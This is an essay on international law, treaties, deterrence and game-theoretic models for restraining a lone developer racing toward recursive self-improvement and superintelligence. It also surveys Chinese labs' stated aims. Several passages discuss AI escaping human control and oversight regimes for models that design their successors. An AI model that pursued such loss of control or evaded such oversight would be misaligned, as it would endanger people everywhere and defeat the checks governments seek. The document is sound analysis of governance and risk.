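Dario Amodei told the United Nations in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). About 96% of people live outside the United States. They would face the same danger as Americans if an American project got out of control, but they have no vote on the officials who could halt it. A government that backs the project has an even weaker claim to judge it on their behalf.

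A credible risk of killing people everywhere would justify foreign interference by almost any standard, and international law already has a rule for much smaller dangers. There are still good reasons to set a high standard. Many countries impose some risk on foreigners, for instance through carbon emissions or nuclear power stations, and few people think that foreigners should therefore get a veto. Some of the governments asking for a say would also be dictatorships, and others would be commercial rivals that would like the leader slowed.

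### The duty to prevent harm abroad

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no country may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay for the damage, although a private company had caused it, and the tribunal set limits on the smelter's emissions.

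The Trail farmers could point to ruined crops. For dangers that have not yet caused harm, the main text is a set of articles on prevention that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. They cover activities with a high probability of significant harm abroad and also those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which is how many AI researchers would describe RSI. A state that hosts such an activity must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or reduce the risk. In particular, it must:

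1. forbid the activity unless the state has authorised it;
2. assess the risk before deciding;
3. notify the states likely to suffer, and wait up to six months for their replies;
4. consult them if they ask, and look for a solution that balances everyone's interests.

A government hosting an RSI project would have to license it, publish or share an assessment, and notify nearly every country in the world. The six months could delay the project longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, though probably only once, not before each new model. But the other countries would get no veto. If the consultations failed, the host could go ahead after taking their interests into account, and it could withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence, which means the state must try as hard as the danger warrants but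 does not guarantee the result.

A government could also dispute whether the articles apply. They cover harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", which fits an engineered disease better than a cyberattack. The articles are also not a treaty, although the International Court of Justice treats the basic duty to prevent serious environmental harm as binding on all states.

Enforcement is much harder. In 2006 Argentina asked the International Court of Justice to suspend construction of pulp mills on the Uruguayan side of a shared river, and it refused. In 2010 the court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult Argentina, but let the finished mill keep running. Argentina got a hearing only because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in a treaty about the river. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of that jurisdiction in the 1980s,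 and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Either country can also veto action by the UN Security Council.

Two weaker options remain. The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the racer's consent, as it did on climate change. If the host country has broken its duties, an injured state can suspend some of its own obligations to the host, such as trade commitments, until the host complies. These countermeasures cannot include force.

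### A treaty to halt superintelligence

A treaty could replace this vague duty with definite limits. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The parties would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of computing operations used in training.

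| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Anything below 10²² operations | No approval needed |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024.

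Inspectors have to be able to find the chips. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. At a realistic speed, 16 of these chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would take about two years for anyone who stayed just under the limit to avoid inspection.

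The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve in three years what now takes 27 times as many, so a fixed limit would soon restrict little. Limits on computing power alone would be especially weak against RSI, because a system that improves AI research would make the computing power needed fall faster.

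The draft treaty is also out of date on recursive self-improvement, because it lets people keep using existing models and focuses on preventing the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the world should stop before anyone trains an AI that can automate much of AI research, because once such an AI exists, governments would also have to control its use, which is more intrusive. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's model research, so a treaty signed now would need those controls, and inspectors would have to distinguish a model designing its successor from a model doing ordinary programming.

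Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would each have a veto on the Executive Council that runs it. Any party could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously. If the lone racer were the United States or China, it could therefore block an inspection of itself. The proposal partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the monitoring data and letting each run its own verification. That might satisfy the two of them, but a third country would have to trust the United States and China.

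A country that stays out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. It could then face sanctions and, as a last resort, what the draft calls Protective Actions, which may include military force. Such force would have to be proportionate, aimed only at stopping the AI project, and accompanied by a public statement of what would end the use of force. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the other members could still use force against it afterwards.

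Members of a treaty can promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but that promise would not bind a country outside it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. Most international lawyers also reject the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent. If both great powers had joined, the plan could probably contain a small country that refused to. It offers no good way to stop a nuclear-armed racer that refuses to sign, though the members could still deny it some supplies. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

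### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think rival powers can restrain a racer without a treaty, by threatening to wreck its project. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out this theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

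Suppose country A tries to build superintelligence and country B finds out. If A succeeds and keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate B. If A loses control, B may be destroyed along with A. Both outcomes could be worse for B than the consequences of sabotaging the project, so B has reason to stop it. A can foresee this, and large AI projects are hard to protect, so A holds back.

This works only if A knows which activity would provoke B, B can see that activity in time and disable the project, and A believes that B would do it. A must also expect B to leave it alone if it avoids that activity, since otherwise A gains nothing by holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the threat clearer, build data centres away from cities, and allow more inspection so that nobody attacks by mistake.

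The size of the prize pulls in two directions. Let *s* be the chance that B notices the project and stops it, *V* what A gains by winning and *C* what A loses if B stops it. A will race if

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *s* × *C*.

If A would gain 20 times as much by winning as it would lose in a failed attempt, B can deter A only if *s* is above about 95%. The belief that superintelligence would decide everything makes B more willing to strike, but it also makes A much harder to deter. A large risk that A would lose control of the system lowers *V* only if A's leaders believe in that risk.

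David Abecassis, one of the drafters of the treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs a much clearer red line, set well before the dangerous point. Full recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate, but a project could approach it gradually by handing tasks over to AI one at a time. B would then have to risk a war over the difference between, say, 80% and 90% automation.

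The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival can count data centres from above but can't easily see a better training method, so it may miss a real breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. Under nuclear deterrence, a country can wait until an attack has happened and then retaliate, but MAIM requires B to act before A succeeds, on whatever evidence it has.

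Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned of escalation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). An attack on another great power's territory could start a war, and a leader who knows this may hesitate until it is too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence in their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They may be right that rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses the theory. That is a good reason to agree on red lines and warnings in advance, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would reliably stop a determined racer.

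In a one-sided race, the threat of sabotage is no longer mutual, because the other countries have no comparable project for the racer to target. The racer can still retaliate in other ways. A country that isn't racing may doubt that superintelligence is close or decisive, and so have little reason to risk a war over it. The threat is most believable from a country that stays out because it fears the technology. Even then, only a handful of states could carry it out, and most of the people exposed to the danger would have no more say than before.

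### What governments agreed in the autumn of 2026

Governments and UN officials issued a series of appeals and agreements that autumn. None of them legally obliges anyone to halt an AI project.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, came closest to asking for a halt. In an open letter on 14 September, he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, adds that Türk urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. The request is clear and targets the right activity. Türk's office can investigate and embarrass governments, but it cannot give them orders.

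A week later, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the website of the President of Finland. The original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none came from the United States or China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The leaders ask companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but do not say what law would require it, and such testing would not cover models kept for internal use. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. As described, this institution could call a meeting but could not halt a system itself.

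On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the framework. The UN's record on autonomous weapons is discouraging. Governments discussed them for 13 years before agreeing in November to start drafting rules, which may not be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported.

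One advantage of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is that some of the companies signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate, and they set no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

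On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but it is still only a plan. The G20 is a better forum than most because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so a racer could weaken or block the text.

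After a summit in Washington, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, made a narrower agreement to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" wherever Beijing writes "AI". "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two countries have not opened talks on superintelligence in the usual sense. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's dismissal of the idea that AI threatens humanity with Xi Jinping's insistence on human control.

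The channel could help after an accident. If a runaway system attacked Chinese networks from American servers, a quick warning might keep Beijing from mistaking the attack for an act of war. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. A government can also warn the other side about its own project without halting the project.

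### What countries outside the race could withhold

Countries that aren't racing still control some of the things a racer needs. In Miller's theory of remedial responsibility, this control counts as capacity, and some countries have much more of it than others.

The Netherlands may have the most leverage for its size. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on German optics. Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory, and Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips. The Dutch and German leaders signed the September call, but nobody from Japan, South Korea or Taiwan was among the original signatories.

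An embargo by these countries would work slowly. The racer would keep the chips it already had, and its researchers could still find better ways to use them. Stopping chip deliveries would limit its growth within months, while stopping sales of the machines could take years to have much effect. An embargo would therefore have to start well before the dangerous point, but that is when governments are least likely to agree that it is necessary.

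The racer could also retaliate against countries that cut off its supplies. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and ASML's machines contain American technology that the US government can withhold. The Dutch government restricted exports of chip-making machines to China in 2023 after American pressure. Suppliers can help contain a Chinese racer because the United States wants them to, but containing an American one would mean defying the country that protects them. Each supplier would also prefer that another acted first.

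Other countries can more easily use access to their markets as leverage. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month, and OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks to get the block lifted. Losing the whole European market would hurt a company far more, but one that expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) to make it enormously rich might accept the loss, or keep its best model at home and sell Europe an older one.

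Some countries host the racer's computers. OpenAI announced large data-centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and both countries signed the September call. A host government can order a data centre to stop a training run without crossing a border or asking the Security Council. The developer would probably move the work home, but if computing power were scarce, moving could delay it by months. A host that wants the jobs and investment would be reluctant to give that order. It could instead ask for inspection rights before construction, when it has the most bargaining power.

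International opinion has some value if the racer is a democracy. A ruling against the project by the International Court of Justice, or a vote against it by most of the General Assembly, would give the racer's voters, engineers and shareholders an argument for stopping it. Smaller countries can also work on the verification that a real halt would need. Brakel wants governments to spend more on hardware that could show what AI chips are doing, so that it is ready if the United States and China ever make a deal. Norway or Singapore could pay for that research now, without waiting for Washington or Beijing.

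## How long a leader can stop before it is overtaken

People who want the leader to stop alone and people who don't disagree first about whether it would achieve anything. If a follower builds the same dangerous system a few weeks later, the leader has given up its place for very little. The time a halt buys depends on the lead, the length of the pause and the catch-up pace, which is how fast the follower advances while the leader stands still, as a fraction of the leader's normal speed:

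remaining lead = lead − (catch-up pace × length of pause)

Suppose the leader is 8 months ahead and stops for 6. The lead has to be measured in months of the leader's normal progress, because a follower at half that speed would need 16 months to cover it.

| Catch-up pace | Lead left after the pause | Longest pause before the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 5 months | 16 months |
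| 0 | 8 months | No limit |

The others' pace is near zero if they have stopped or never started, but it may be close to 1 if they are trying hard, even from far behind.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that followers keep the same pace when the leader stops. A halt leaves them with less to copy, but it may also make them try harder.

### Less to copy

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the first of these effects. The follower's own research adds a steady amount each month, while copying closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If δ is that share and *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

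ln(1 + *u*) / δ months.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace, with a fifth of its progress coming from its own research and the rest from copying. Then *u* is 4 and δ is about 0.13. After the leader halts, the follower covers the first half of the gap in just under four months. By then it is copying only half as much, so the second half takes more than eight months. It draws level after about 12 months, twice the length of the original lead.

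Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up over time, also gives 12 months, because Gan chose its settings to match the AI Futures Project's figures of a four-to-eight-month lead and a catch-up time of roughly a year. (In written testimony to Congress, Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind American ones.) Those figures imply that copying initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress, but nobody has measured this share. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, and copied nothing, would catch up in only 4.4 months, because it would have more chips than the leader had at the same stage. A leader deciding how long it can stop therefore needs to know how its rival has been keeping up.

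Slowing down can put the lead at much less risk than stopping. In Gan's main scenario, the leader normally spends half its computing power on making its models more capable. It could cut that share to just under 1% and never fall behind, although it would end up barely in front. The leader could also make its lead last longer by guarding its methods better. Halving the rate at which the follower copies them adds about three months to the catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls are meant to slow, adds only a little over one month.

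A lead loses some of its value even when rivals have also stopped, because the world keeps making chips. If both countries pause for two years and the follower then secretly restarts, it needs less than six months, instead of 12, to reach the level where the leader stopped. The gap in capability is the same, but the leader has less time to notice and respond.

Gan also estimates how a lone halt would affect safety. He assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops at full speed and has no follower. With a follower also racing, the chance is 80%. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27%.

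That result suggests that a lone stop can help, but it assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If the follower still completes its own, less careful project, the leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. The chance drops to 47% if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, so a leader that stops while a rival races should give its safety research away. This problem doesn't arise if the leader has no rival project behind it.

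Adding a second racer can make a helpful rule harmful. Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. With no follower, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a follower, the ceiling raises that chance from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

Gan fixes the follower's effort in advance, so the follower never responds to the leader's halt by trying harder. This is the model's weakest assumption for this question, because critics of a unilateral halt mostly fear that response.

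### Does a wide gap make the leader careful?

A leader can use its lead to take more care without stopping. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care to expect when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

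Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is

gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth 0.3, so it doesn't undercut. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and would do better by undercutting.

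The leader takes steadily more precautions as the gap between the teams widens, from none when they are level to every precaution at a gap of 0.5. At any smaller gap, greater enmity makes the leader less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result concerns information. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

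| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, although when enmity is low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. This comparison averages over close and lopsided races, but in a lopsided race, knowing the rival's capability makes the leader safer. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2 and its rival's is 0.1. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 in case the rival is close. If it knows both, it chooses 1. A lone racer that doesn't realise it is alone therefore takes a large, unnecessary risk.

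The model underestimates the risk from a lone racer. It assumes that teams cut corners only to beat each other, and that any team willing to work slowly can make its system completely safe, so a team with no rivals would build a perfectly safe system. But nobody yet knows how to build a perfectly safe AI system, even slowly, and a real company also faces pressure from investors and customers.

Profit alone can keep a leader racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily at less than their top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, they can hold each other to the pace of safety knowledge, and perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.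 At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh's theorems concern two active firms, but their equations also show what happens if one stops for good. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Suppose the risk is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. Two evenly matched firms are then better off keeping to the speed of safety if the risk exceeds

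(1 − *g*) × (α − β).

A lone firm does so only if the risk exceeds

(1 − *g*) × α,

which is higher. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, two rivals would both gain from slowing down together, but a firm on its own would race. Each rival's progress partly cancels what the other gains from speed, whereas a lone firm keeps the whole gain.

So a leader without a rival has one less excuse for racing, but it may still want to race. This conclusion depends on the assumption that firms care only about their profits and that their owners lose nothing else in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they took any of society's losses into account. They also assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so the leader in their model can't use a pause to speed up safety research, which is a large part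 of the case for pausing.

### Would a halt bring the rival back?

In the preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader and a laggard can agree not to race. In their model, two countries build up AI knowledge through research, which costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. The first to reach "transformative AI" gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss. The countries can strike a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up the race in return for some of the leader's older discoveries.

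In an example with high stakes, the bargain works at only one distance:

- One discovery apart, the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of winning.
- Two apart, both accept.
- Three or more apart, the leader refuses, because the laggard is too unlikely to catch up to be worth paying.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning keeps doing research. If those advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal.

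A distant rival has little to bargain with because it can only offer to stay out of a race it would probably lose. If the leader paid it over time to stay out, the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and a rival paid in advance could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology works better because it keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal.

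When this bargain succeeds, however, only the laggard stops, and the leader keeps racing alone to build transformative AI. Stafford and Trager assume that reaching transformative AI only benefits the winner and that accidents happen only along the way. This is a serious weakness if people fear the final system itself, because the assumption gives the leader no reason to stop before building it. A laggard that wants the leader to halt would need to offer something else, such as chip-making equipment or access to its market.

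*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to pause or to race to superintelligence. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of it. Depending on the gap between the countries and how much they fear losing control, there are four possibilities: both pause, both race, each is willing to pause if the other does, or the front-runner pauses while the laggard races. Opponents of stopping alone expect the last, which the paper calls "Subversion".

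Their formulas show how this arises when the gap is fairly wide, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If both countries pause, the laggard has about a 5% chance of eventually getting there first. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 18%. Racing is therefore worthwhile for the laggard unless it thinks losing control would be about four times as bad as winning would be good. With the same gap, the leader prefers to pause even if it expects the laggard to race.

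As the gap widens further, the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model keeps racing even though its chance of winning shrinks to almost nothing, because racing costs it nothing. In Stafford and Trager's version, research costs money and a hopeless laggard may drop out, which is more realistic because a real frontier project costs billions. Roussel and colleagues also have each country choose only once, so a leader that pauses can't resume when it sees the laggard catching up.

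Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change course, which makes slowing down alone much less risky. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the first firm resumes racing and ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. The firm therefore loses little by finding out how its rival will respond, which supports Irving's plan for a company to pause first and resume if the others don't follow.

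The example assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that delay releasing new models. At intermediate levels of risk, joint restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a firm could otherwise build a large secret lead before its rival reacted. Leading companies now hold stronger models than those they have released, so this is a real concern. It matters less when only one party is racing, because there is no joint restraint to break down.

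### One judge or several

The number of parties able to build a system also affects the chance that somebody builds it by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider parties who all want what is best for everyone but may misjudge what that is. If any of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for the rest. When each of *N* parties has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

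1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For five parties that each make this mistake one time in ten, the chance is 41%. The same error rate gives very different results under other arrangements:

| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Any one of five parties | 41% |
| A single party | 10% |
| A majority of five parties | 0.9% |

A one-sided race is safer than a crowded one in this respect, because only one party can make the mistake, but nobody corrects that party's bias. Bostrom and colleagues similarly note that letting the tallest person decide would remove the unilateralist's curse but not correct that person's own errors. If the hope of enormous profits makes a lone developer misjudge danger four times in ten, it is about as dangerous as five unbiased developers acting separately. A majority of those five would be wrong much less often, which is a reason to give outsiders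 a say in the decision without giving them the means to build the system.

A developer that is building alone because the others judged the work too dangerous has a special reason to doubt its own judgment. Suppose a project is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of five developers judges correctly nine times in ten. Four decide it is dangerous and stop, while the fifth decides it is safe. From its own judgment alone, the fifth would put the odds at nine to one in favour of safety. Once it counts the other four judgments, the odds are 729 to one against safety. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, in which a party asks what it should believe given that it is the most optimistic of the group. The correction doesn't apply to a leader whose rivals merely lack money or chips, because they have expressed no judgment about the danger.

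Those odds assume that the parties' errors are independent, which is the model's weakest assumption. AI companies read the same papers, hire from one another and run similar tests, so they may all miss the same danger. If they always made the same errors, all three arrangements in the table would have the same 10% chance of failure. Companies also stop for reasons unrelated to danger, such as cost.

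Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse is a real problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history may not support their advice to defer to the group. Much progress came from people who ignored the majority, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the problem doesn't affect every kind of agent, and a party that knows about the curse can allow for it. Neither objection gives a developer a strong reason to go ahead when its mistake could kill everyone. Far less was at stake in Ellsberg's leak, and a company that profits from going ahead may not allow for the curse even if it knows about it.

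The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a project. If five governments each had a veto over a safe system, and each independently misjudged it as dangerous one time in ten, at least one would block it 41% of the time. They could reconsider the veto the following year, but might not get the chance to correct the mistake of launching a dangerous system.

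## Whether only one party is in fact racing

Whether anyone is racing alone in late 2026 depends on whether one counts companies or countries. At least three American companies are trying to get AI to build its own successors, and they are close together, so no company is racing alone. The contest between countries is much more lopsided. China's government has not made AGI its main aim, but several Chinese companies have, and they have a small fraction of America's computing power.

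### What Beijing wants from AI

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the idea of an AGI race between the United States and China a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". Chinese companies mostly compete on other things, which Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* lists as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. They have little choice because they can't match American spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The Chinese government also promotes adoption through its "AI Plus" programme, which is meant to spread AI through factories, schools and hospitals.

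In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China was racing to build AGI, and judged that the sceptic had the better case. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, first endorsed AGI in 2023, it used a Chinese term that can also mean "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later an article in the *People's Daily* explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task. One ministry funded "AGI" projects, but it grouped them with the metaverse and had in mind data centres of 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. China had plenty of chips, but they were scattered across small sites, and anyone convinced that AGI was near would have tried to gather them.

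Part of this case is out of date. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists AGI separately from general-purpose models and promises to "explore pathways" towards it. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian concludes that the milder translation no longer works, but still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

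The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces the goal back to a 2017 government plan that included theories of general AI among its research aims. The Beijing city government and two ministries backed an institute for AGI in 2020, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. On this account, the Party sees no conflict between applications and AGI, because applications bring growth and public support while frontier research keeps the technology out of foreign hands.

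That last point is a good one, since an interest in factories does not show indifference to AGI. But much of the argument depends on the same ambiguous term, or on speeches in which Xi did not use it. A government can also want AGI without racing to build it, and milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035 do not suggest much hurry.

China's AI spending is just as hard to interpret. The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, and the state's latest chip fund has $47 billion. A country might spend heavily on chips because it was racing to AGI or only because it feared losing access to foreign ones. China's import policy is better evidence. Brookings reports that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry, which a government desperate to reach AGI first probably wouldn't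 have done.

### What Chinese companies are trying to build

Some Chinese companies are much more ambitious than their government. The clearest case is DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025. In July 2026, a transcript leaked of a May meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. The transcript is probably genuine, although DeepSeek did not confirm it and Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified it. Liang was annoyed enough by the reports to suspend a further funding round, and *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the text.

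Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on what leads to AGI and treats its consumer and business products as by-products. He expects models to learn continually first, and then to develop their own next versions. According to the translation in The Low Down, DeepSeek judges a new model first by whether it speeds up work on the next one, which Liang called "the fastest route to AGI". DeepSeek is therefore deliberately pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI), though only a partial form so far, because the models cannot yet do this work without people.

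DeepSeek has company:

- Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal.
- Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls RSI a critical path to AGI and warns of the risks to human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", reports jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.
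- Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model development, told an audience of officials and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the year's biggest trend in AI, as reported by Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*.

Founders raising money have reasons to talk like this. Qian therefore prefers to look at what labs do, and finds that some do the work without announcing it. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that fed its agents' experience back into training and found over 100 new neural-network designs in two days, but did not mention RSI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, also didn't mention RSI when it said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

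But the argument from conduct is weaker than it first seems. As Qian points out, automating programming is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI. MiniMax's 80% would look the same if the company only wanted to save on salaries. The evidence does show that Chinese labs would not have to start from nothing if they decided to race.

Many Chinese researchers also expect human-level AI to take longer. They think AI will first need to learn from the physical world through robots, and a robot can't gather experience as fast as a program can rewrite code. Qian suspects that they hold this view partly because China has many robot factories and few advanced chips.

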